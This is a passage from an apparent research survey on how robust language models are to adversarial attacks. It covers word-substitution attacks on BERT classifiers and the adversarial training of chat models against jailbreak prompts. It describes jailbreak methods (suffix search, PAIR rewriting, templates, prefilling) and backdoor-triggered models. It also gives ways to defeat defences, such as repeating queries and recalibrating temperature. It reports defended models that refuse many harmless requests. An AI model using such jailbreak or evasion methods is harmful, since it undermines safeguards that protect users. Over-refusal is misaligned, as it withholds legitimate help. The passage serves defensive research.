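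Li and colleagues took the similarity threshold of 0.84 from earlier work and did not vary it. Hoang and colleagues followed the same rules, but their list of limits gives the share of changed words twice and leaves out the similarity threshold. A stricter threshold, if they used one, could explain some of the difference between their 36.8% for an ordinary BERT and the earlier 19.1%.

The four limits also don't include a minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. When researchers tested attack rules one at a time, this rule mattered most.

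### How often the attacked texts are valid

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* asked crowdworkers whether an attack's changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each of 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the paper's pass mark of 4 ("agree").

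In one example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the attacked text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. People shown a mixture of real and attacked snippets could tell which was which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined individual swaps to find out why the adversarial texts are so poor. They used WordNet, a database that lists a word's synonyms separately for each of its senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits, but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in another sense. The attack PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet without checking the sense. Of the 26,600 swaps it made in successful attacks on AG News articles, only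 20% used a synonym for the original word's sense in the text, and 75% used a synonym for a different sense.

Attacks that don't use WordNet start from even worse candidates. For the words that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates each from the counter-fitted table and from BERT's predictions. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 from the table were synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.08 from BERT when the original word was masked and 0.14 when it wasn't. At least 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. Allowing an attack 50 candidates for each word therefore mostly adds words that aren't synonyms.

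Sentence similarity doesn't reliably filter out word substitutions that change the meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, the similarity score mostly stayed above 0.80, which is not far below the usual threshold. Antonyms lowered the score about as little as synonyms did.

These counts probably make the attacks look worse than they are. An automatic tool assigned each word's sense, and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute. A clumsy swap can also leave the right answer unchanged, especially when the task is only sorting news by topic. In Jin and colleagues' check, people gave attacked film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, though AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw.

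Some other kinds of edit appear less likely to change the correct answer. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) describes an attack that adds grammatical mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 200 attacked texts, and their answers stayed the same on about 88% of them. The check was small and the labellers knew the project, but for entailment the figure isn't far below the 92% agreement among the original annotators.

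#### Stricter rules

The team behind *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that its changes preserved the meaning. The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, requires a similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement, where TextFooler requires 0.5. It also requires a sentence similarity of 0.98 and rejects any edit in which a grammar checker finds a new error. (The 0.98 comes from a different sentence model, so it isn't on the same scale as 0.84.)

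The table shows how often each version fooled an ordinary BERT, in percent. The last three columns give the rates after the researchers removed one of TFAdjusted's rules.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No grammar rule | No sentence rule | No word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| Film-review snippets | 86.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
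| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 |

Under the strict rules, an undefended BERT withstands the attack on roughly nine in ten texts. Most of the vulnerability in the standard tests therefore depends on swaps that people don't clearly accept as preserving the meaning.

TFAdjusted's rules are also imperfect. Chiang and Lee found that different forms of the same word usually have a higher similarity score than true synonyms. A high threshold therefore blocks many good synonyms and lets through changes such as "film" to "films", which was enough to fool BERT in one of TFAdjusted's examples. The grammar checker also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of about 1,000 news texts, it flagged only 0.97 errors per text. Some of TFAdjusted's successful attacks are therefore probably ungrammatical, and its rules forbid many rewordings that a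 careful human attacker could use.

How strict the attack rules should be depends on the attacker's purpose. People who share pirated documents, for instance, may know that someone has altered the text to get past a filter and not care how it reads. Such an attacker can accept bad grammar, but not a change that spoils the message.

Invalid swaps make it especially hard to judge embedding-space training. Suppose an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review. The test counts a change to a negative answer as a failure, even though that answer may be right. A model that has learned to ignore shifts in its embeddings may keep the old answer, which the test counts as a success. Some of the gains from FreeLB and similar methods could therefore come from ignoring changes in meaning. Measuring how much would require relabeling the texts that fooled the ordinary model but not the defended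 one.

### Greedy search and slower search

Comparisons between attacks often confuse a better search with looser rules. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than the genetic attack, but it also accepted less similar words, with a similarity threshold of 0.5 against the genetic attack's 0.75. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tested both searches under the same rules by attacking BERT on 1,000 film-review snippets. Under TextFooler's rules, its greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. Under stricter rules, the greedy search succeeded 10.6% of the time and the genetic search 12.0%.

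Under the looser rules, the slower search cut the share of texts that survived from 8.9% to 5.0%, using about 40 times as many queries. An undefended model fails so often that a better search can find few additional failures. A defended model fails less often, so the choice of search can matter more, and the defence can also interfere with the search itself.

### Defences that disrupt the search

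TextFooler depends on the model's confidence score, so a defence can defeat it by making that score uninformative, even if damaging edits remain just as common. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would use a different signal.

#### Averaging and voting

The clearest example in Li and colleagues' experiments is SAFER, which runs a BERT model on many copies of a text with randomly swapped synonyms. The predictions can be combined by averaging the model's scores or by voting, which picks the label predicted for the most copies. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, though accuracy on unattacked articles was 94.3% with both methods.

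Suppose a swap lowers the model's confidence in the right label from 95% to 70% on every copy. With averaging, the score falls by 25 points, so TextFooler keeps the swap and moves on to the next word. With voting, the copies are unanimous for the right label both before and after the swap. TextFooler detects no progress and skips the word, although a second swap might have changed the answer.

RanMASK gained in the same way, from 21.5% accuracy with averaging to 68.6% with voting when it hid 5% of the words. Li and colleagues therefore used averaging in their main comparison and recommend that others do the same. Voting would still hinder a real attacker using TextFooler, but the score of 78.6% doesn't show how the model would do against an attack that needs only the predicted label.

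#### Random noise at test time

Hoang and colleagues designed their defence, AdvFooler, to disrupt an attack's search for words to change. It adds fresh random noise inside the model each time the model processes a text, so an attack that ranks words by their effect on the model's score often picks the wrong ones. Adding AdvFooler to a BERT model trained with FreeLB raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack on AG News from 49.9% to 63.2%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by half a percentage point.

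An attacker who knows about the noise can submit the same text several times and average the scores. If $I$ is the true effect of deleting a word and one noisy measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ measurements has

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar I] \approx I, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar I) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Repeating each query sixteen times would cut the typical error to a quarter. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say they did not test an attacker who repeats queries. The extra 13 points may therefore protect mainly against attackers who don't or can't do so.

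#### Overconfident models

A model can also disrupt the search without anyone intending it to. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this by changing the temperature, a number $T$ that divides the model's raw scores $l_c$ before they become probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Changing $T$ never changes which label scores highest. Suppose the raw scores for two labels are 4 and 0. At $T = 1$, the model gives the first label a probability of 98.2%. A swap that lowers its score to 2 reduces this to 88.1%, so an attack can detect that the swap helped. At $T = 0.1$, the probability falls short of 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ before the swap and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ after it. A computer working to seven digits would round both to exactly 1.

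They tested this with DeBERTa on film-review snippets. To undo the effect, an attacker chooses the value of $T$ that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on some labelled examples. The attacker then runs the search on a copy calibrated with this $T$ and submits the resulting texts to the original model. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary attack | Attack after calibration |
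|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | – |
| The same model with a very low temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD | 19.9 | – |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | – |

The model in the second row gives the same answers as the ordinary model on every possible text, so it can't be more robust. Its apparent gain of 36.5 points occurs only because the search fails.

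PGD's apparent gain of about 40 points also disappears. Raina and colleagues traced it to gradient normalisation, a training step that rescales the gradient and makes the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Since this happened in ordinary training too, the embedding shifts can't be the cause. (FreeLB also rescales a gradient, but it is the one that moves the shift, not the one that updates the model.)

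Calibration doesn't seem to explain the gains from embedding-space training in general. Without gradient normalisation, PGD's average confidence on ordinary text was 97.6%, close to the ordinary model's 97.1%. But PGD and FreeLB gained only about two points under TextFooler in this experiment, far less than the 12 to 19 points FreeLB gained on BERT in the 2021 comparison. Under the other three attacks, FreeLB gained 1 to 4 points.

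Raising the temperature during training helped more than FreeLB did. With $T = 200$ in training and normalised gradients, ordinary fine-tuning reached 26.8% under TextFooler even after calibration. Adding FreeLB to the same recipe gave 25.2%. The 26.8% figure varied a lot between runs, so FreeLB's embedding shifts added no measurable benefit.

A calibration check would be especially useful for FAT, the method Yang, Liu and He proposed in 2025, because most of its gains came from longer training, which tends to make a classifier more confident. Some of those gains might therefore come from higher confidence disrupting the attack's search.

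Gradient-based attacks can fail because embedding-space training tends to shrink gradients. This may be why A2T did poorly against Altinisik and colleagues' PGD-trained BERT, which TextFooler fooled easily. A model that withstands a gradient-based attack but not a simple trial-and-error one is probably less robust than it appears from the first attack alone.

### What a sound test would need

To test a model trained on embedding shifts, researchers need a search that uses gradients but always ends with real tokens. Gradients let the search consider many changes together, while a greedy attack commits to one word at a time. Researchers should also calibrate the model first and include an attack that uses no gradients, in case the model's output scores or gradients are misleading.

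Evaluators should run the search several times from different starting points and count a text as safe only if every run fails. If each run had a 50% chance of finding a damaging edit when one existed, and the runs were independent, ten runs would miss only about one in a thousand vulnerable texts. Real runs aren't fully independent, so the benefit is smaller, but a single run gives little evidence about the edits it didn't reach.

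Evaluators should also increase the attack budget until accuracy stops falling. Li and colleagues did this for the number of candidates, using an ordinary BERT. A defended model needs its own curve of accuracy against budget, because a defence may only increase the budget an attack needs to succeed.

Human raters should then check whether the original labels still apply to the texts that fooled the model. The wording of the question matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Even with the paper's more careful question, only about five of the ten raters typically chose the same answer for a text, so each text needs several raters.

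Testing a defence also requires more than one training run. The same team retrained BERT on attacked texts with five random seeds and found that robustness varied considerably between seeds, and even between epochs of the same run. They suggest that an earlier report of greater robustness from such training may have been based on a single model that happened to be more robust.

Running the defended model on the unaltered texts in the same format also helps, because it would catch low scores caused by answers in the wrong form. Such answers probably explain the score of 2.6 that Deniz and colleagues report for a fine-tuned Llama model.

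### A gradient-guided attack on FreeLB

The test by Hou and colleagues comes closest to these requirements among those published. Their attack, TextGrad, assigns a probability to changing each token and to each possible replacement. It draws sample texts from these probabilities, uses the model's gradients to adjust the probabilities, and repeats. Each sample is made of real tokens, and the attack searches over which tokens to change and their replacements at the same time.

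The experiments used BERT models on SST-2 and allowed attacks to change up to 25% of each sentence. PGD and FreeLB training had no radius limit, as in FreeLB++, so an unusually small radius can't explain the results. The defended models were attacked with TextGrad, using 20 steps and 10 restarts.

The comparison also includes a greedy attack that uses the same replacement candidates as TextGrad, which helps separate the effect of the search from the effect of the candidates. The figures are attack success rates in percent, and TextGrad's are calculated from the models' accuracy before and after the attack.

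| Attack | Ordinary BERT | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | 87.8 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| TextGrad | 93.5 | 89.0 | 92.2 |

FreeLB lowered the attack success rate by 10.8 points for TextFooler and 9.2 for the other greedy attack, but only 1.3 for TextGrad. Since TextGrad and the second greedy attack choose from the same candidates, most of FreeLB's protection in this test seems to have depended on the weakness of greedy search. FreeLB's accuracy was 26.2% under TextFooler but 7.3% under TextGrad, compared with 6.0% for ordinary BERT under TextGrad. PGD kept more of its advantage, with an accuracy of 10.2% under TextGrad.

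On the entailment dataset RTE, TextGrad fooled the FreeLB model 78.1% of the time and the ordinary model 71.9% of the time. RTE has only about 280 development examples, so the difference could be due to chance.

TextGrad's rules are loose, however. It takes candidate replacements from a language model's predictions for the unmasked text, and in Chiang and Lee's count an average of only 0.14 out of 30 such candidates were synonyms in the right sense. Hou and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural wording, and TextGrad did better than BAE in their human evaluation. But beating BAE doesn't establish that the original labels still apply. Many of the texts that fooled the FreeLB model may have deserved a different label, so 7.3% probably understates the model's robustness to valid edits.

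They also varied the attack budget only for ordinary BERT. When TextGrad can change 25% of the words, it may defeat any modest defence. FreeLB might keep more of its advantage if the attacker could change only one or two words, which would be a more realistic threat in many settings.

Training on texts generated by TextGrad gave much higher accuracy under TextGrad, 50.6%, though this model was tested on the same attack used in its training. It also scored 33.9% under TextFooler, which wasn't used in its training, compared with FreeLB's 26.2%. But its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.1% to 80.4%, a drop that FreeLB doesn't cause.

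Yang, Liu and He's 2025 test of FAT meets the first requirement because it includes the gradient-guided attack GBDA. FAT kept much of its advantage over ordinary BERT under that attack, unlike FreeLB under TextGrad on SST-2. On AG News, FAT still did much worse under GBDA than under TextFooler. GBDA draws replacements from the model's whole vocabulary, so some of that drop may come from invalid swaps rather than better search. Running TextGrad with restarts on a calibrated FAT model, and having people relabel the texts that fooled it, would help distinguish these two causes.

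## Embedding-space training of chat models against jailbreak prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but prompts called "jailbreaks" can get a harmful answer anyway. Since 2024, researchers have used embedding-space training to make the models refuse these prompts too. Earlier work used this training to prevent models from assigning wrong labels.

The attacker has much more freedom than in the tests on BERT. A jailbreak prompt can use any wording and be any length, so there is no limit on changed words or similarity to an original text. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. The tests below use a few kinds of attack:

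- Suffix search adds a string of tokens to the request and adjusts it to make a compliant answer more likely. The standard version, GCG, uses the model's gradients.
- Rewriting changes how the request is put. In PAIR and TAP, another language model does the rewriting and tries again after seeing the target's replies.
- Templates surround the request with text that people wrote or that an algorithm evolved, as in AutoDAN.
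- Examples of compliance fill the prompt with obliging answers to other requests.

Nearly all of these prompts have a different number of tokens from the plain request, so shifting the request's embeddings cannot produce them.

### Losses that push towards refusal

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on embedding shifts nevertheless protects against attacks in text. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), pairs each harmful request with a compliant answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

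CAT shifts the embeddings of the request in the direction that makes the compliant answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \leq \epsilon \text{ for every } i} \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid X + \delta)$$

The search takes ten gradient steps. FreeLB looks for a shift that makes the right label less likely, while CAT looks for one that produces a particular wrong answer. The model then trains on

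$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[-\tfrac12 \log f_\theta(y \mid X + \delta^*) + \tfrac12 \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid X + \delta^*)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid X)\big]$$

The first term pushes the model towards refusal, and the second pushes it away from compliance. The third preserves usefulness by training the model on ordinary conversations, seven for every harmful request. Without this third term, the model could get a low loss by refusing everything.

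The second term needs a limit because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so training can always reduce the term further by making the compliant answer less likely. In early runs, models that took this too far stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the first two terms once they pass a threshold.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original, $f_0$:

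$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid X+\delta^*)}{f_0(y \mid X)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid X+\delta^*)}{f_0(\hat y \mid X)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the odds of refusing rather than complying are about 7.4 times those in the original model. Larger values of $h$ raise the loss, so training is less likely to push the model towards refusing everything.

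The radius $\epsilon$ applies to each token separately and is a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings. It is 5% for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 7.5% for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma-2B and Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT, the paper gives 10% in one place and 30% in another. In BERT, a moderately common word is nearly a whole embedding length away from its nearest neighbours. If chat models are similar, the perturbations CAT allows are too small to turn even one token into another.

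### Success rates before and after training

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 harmful requests. The attack columns show success rates in percent, and the last column shows the percentage of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered. R2D2, from an earlier paper by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on real suffixes instead of embedding shifts.

| Model | Training | Suffix search | Evolved templates | Rewriting (PAIR) | Examples of compliance | Harmless requests answered |
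|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 100 |
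| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

(The paper's table labels the defended Zephyr as CAPO, but its text and settings indicate CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40.)

Most of these gains are far larger than FreeLB's on BERT. CAT lowered the success rate of suffix search by 20 to 70 percentage points. It was less effective against rewriting, which worked as well as before on Phi-3-Mini and still succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests with Mistral. With 40 requests, each one changes the measured success rate by 2.5 points, and even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

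Xhonneux and colleagues also ran a control that many of the BERT experiments lacked, using the same preference training without the shifts. On Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, this changed the success of suffix search by only one request out of 40. The shifts were therefore essential in this experiment, although the paper doesn't compare them with random noise of the same length. An elaborate search for the shift seems unnecessary, since CAPO lowered the success of suffix search on Gemma by 62.5 points with one gradient step and by 52.5 with the full ten.

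They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding shifts and its resistance to suffix search. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what this correlation would give with only four models, all of them versions of Gemma. The main text reports that larger radii made Gemma more robust and less capable, but an appendix describes the opposite trend, so the effect of the radius is unclear.

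#### Cost

Finding embedding shifts takes much less computation than finding suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction they highlight compares CAPO with R2D2. By the same count, CAT uses about 700 times less computation than R2D2.

The difference in processor time is smaller than the difference in the number of passes, which ignores how many passes a processor can run at once. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) reports that R2D2 took 16 hours on eight processors and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on two, so CAT used about a tenth of the processor time.

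### Shifting the hidden layers

Later layers represent more abstract features of the text, so a small shift there might correspond to a larger change in wording. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore kept Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding shifts and added shifts in four hidden layers. The shift in each layer is limited by its own radius, and the search again aims for a particular harmful answer. They call this targeted latent adversarial training (LAT).

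These are their success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Prefilling" means the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Training | Plain request | Rewriting (PAIR) | Prefilling | Suffix search | Examples plus suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training, no shifts | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
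| With embedding and hidden-layer shifts | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training without shifts produced most of the improvement against suffix search, unlike in Xhonneux and colleagues' control. The two experiments used different harmful requests and different losses, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The shifts mattered most against rewriting attacks, whose success refusal training alone didn't reduce. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train Llama-3 with embedding shifts alone, so the table doesn't show how much embedding and hidden-layer shifts each contributed. On Llama-2, adding hidden-layer shifts to embedding training gave the best average robustness.

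Sheshadri and colleagues also worked with five chat models that had been secretly trained to give harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a particular string. They tried to remove this behaviour without using the string in training, and scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. With one string, the original model scored −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −8.7, and adding hidden-layer shifts found by gradients to that training raised it to 2.7.

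### Requests in different words

Dékány and colleagues retested CAT and LAT with seven kinds of prompt, including plain requests, and counted how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded with at least one of them. Their own method, MixAT, rewords harmful requests using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then shifts the embeddings of the reworded text. It does this in half of the training batches, and in the other half it shifts the embeddings of the plain requests.

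| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| LAT | 97.5 | 67.5 | 75 | – |
| Reworded requests, no shifts | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 7.5 | 15 | 5 | – |

(The text gives 12.5 for MixAT on Zephyr. The LAT figures are for models that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves. The Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released did better, at 40.)

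Training on embedding shifts alone leaves most harmful requests open to an attacker who can try several methods. CAT fails mainly against PAIR. On Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate of suffix search from 70% to 5% and that of human-written templates from 100% to 2.5%, but PAIR's only fell from 82.5% to 72.5%. On Llama-3, PAIR succeeded slightly more often after CAT than before.

A likely explanation is that CAT trains the model to refuse when a prompt contains the words of a harmful request, or something very close to them in embedding space. Suffixes and templates usually leave those words intact, and the extra text around them makes little difference, whereas rewriting the request removes them. FAT, the one-step method from the BERT experiments, had the same weakness, with large gains against word swaps but almost none against rephrased sentences.

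Training on reworded requests without embedding shifts also left Zephyr vulnerable. It nearly eliminated the attack that uses the same persuasion strategies, but suffix search still succeeded 55% of the time. Comparing this version with MixAT slightly overstates the value of the shifts, because this version was also trained without plain requests. A variant called DualAT was trained on plain requests with shifts and reworded requests without them, and attacks succeeded on 22.5% of requests on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3. MixAT, which combines rewording and shifts in the same example, blocked three more requests than DualAT on Zephyr and five more on Llama-3.

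The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks on the original model, the share of requests that succeeded roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama-3. Ivgi and Berant had also found, with smaller models, that training worked better when the attacks were generated on the current model.

#### Later evidence on unfamiliar prompts

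Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the main problem is too little variety in the training requests. A defended model may refuse an elaborate attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. A better search for the worst embedding shift doesn't fix this if the reworded request is far from every training example.

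Their method starts from a harmful answer and uses a second language model to generate prompts that could lead to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best against the model they are defending. They then run CAT on these prompts without a radius, so only the number of steps limits the shift. Li and colleagues had also removed the radius for FreeLB++. Hu and colleagues report much greater robustness than earlier methods. Two of CAT's developers are on the team, so the team's criticism of existing methods also covers those two developers' earlier work.

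In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a different kind of defence, which pushes a model's hidden states towards refusal as it runs without changing its parameters. When they trained the defence only on suffix attacks, the defended Mistral model had a harmfulness score of 9% on those attacks and an average of 32% on five kinds not used in training. They propose training the defence on simulated hidden states that lead to compliance, which requires no jailbreak prompts, and report attack success rates mostly below 5% on three models.

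### A bound for a simplified model

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) try to explain mathematically why training on embedding shifts that match no text helps against jailbreak prompts made of text. They study a small model that learns from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a rule $y = w^\top x$, plus a query $x_q$. The hidden $w$ changes with every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs to predict the query's value, $y_q$.

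The model multiplies each $x$ by an embedding matrix $W$ and passes the result through one simplified attention layer. Training shifts the embedded examples by up to $\epsilon$ each. The attacker instead shifts the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each, as a stand-in for a suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack satisfies

$$\mathcal{R} \leq \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

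where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W$ stretches its input in different directions. If they stay the same, a larger training radius lowers the bound.

The proof needs several simplifying assumptions:

- The inputs and the hidden rules follow normal distributions.
- The attention layer is linear, and its parameters start from a special symmetric arrangement.
- Training minimises an upper limit on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.
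- An embedding has no more entries than the input it represents.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can make only gradual changes to numbers. It doesn't cover replacing one token with another, adding tokens or rewording the query, which account for much of what makes text attacks different. A further complication is that $W$ is learned in training, so its singular values may change when the radius changes.

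There is also a less welcome way for the bound to fall. Take the simplest version of the model, with one-number inputs of variance 1 and many examples. Fu and Wang's solution then predicts approximately

$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2}\, w x_q$$

The right answer is $w x_q$. With $\epsilon = \sigma$ the model predicts half of it, and with $\epsilon = 3\sigma$ a tenth. As the radius grows, the prediction approaches zero for every prompt. A model that always predicts zero is stable but useless, and the $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term absorbs its constant error. The same shrinkage occurred in Altinisik and colleagues' one-number example. The bound can therefore improve either because the model resists the attack or because it stops responding to the prompt.

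#### ER-CAT on six models

The bound is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested ER-CAT on 100 harmful requests, using four suffix attacks and two attacks that rewrite or reframe the request. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks and the win rate on AlpacaEval, the test of answer quality used for NEFTune, here adjusted for length.

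| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

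Attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT than against CAT in 18 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, more often in 13, and equally often in 5. On Vicuna, ER-CAT was less robust than CAT to all six attacks but kept far more of the model's quality. On Llama-3.1, it lost quality without becoming more robust on average. Only Llama-2 and Qwen became clearly more robust with little extra loss of quality.

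These results provide little evidence for or against the theory. The radius was 0.05 throughout, so the experiments don't test whether a larger one helps. The adversarial loss also had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT, compared with 0.5 in CAT. That difference alone could explain why Vicuna was more useful and slightly less robust with ER-CAT than with CAT. Varying $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser.

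The experiment is more informative as an independent retest of CAT. CAT reduced average attack success on every model, but it also lowered every model's win rate, and Mistral's fell from 91% to 16%.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a low attack success rate means little without a test on harmless requests. Standard knowledge tests are a poor substitute because, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. With the formatting, their defended Zephyr model refused 217 of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while the original Zephyr refused none.

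R2D2 learned to treat commands as harmful because the harmful requests in its training data are commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely. Such a model may also comply with a harmful request if it is polite. CAT reduced the success rate of politely worded harmful requests from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral.

Models trained with CAT refuse harmless requests much more often on XSTest, a harder test made up of 250 harmless requests designed to expose excessive refusal. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model answered in Dékány and colleagues' experiments.

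| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 50.0 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| LAT | 93.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | – |
| Reworded requests, no shifts | 94.0 | 84.4 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 47.2 |

CAT made the models refuse about half of these requests. MixAT was more robust than CAT on Zephyr, Llama-3 and the smaller Qwen. It refused fewer requests than CAT on Zephyr, but more on the other two. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests on an easier test, but the same released model answered only 63.6% of XSTest.

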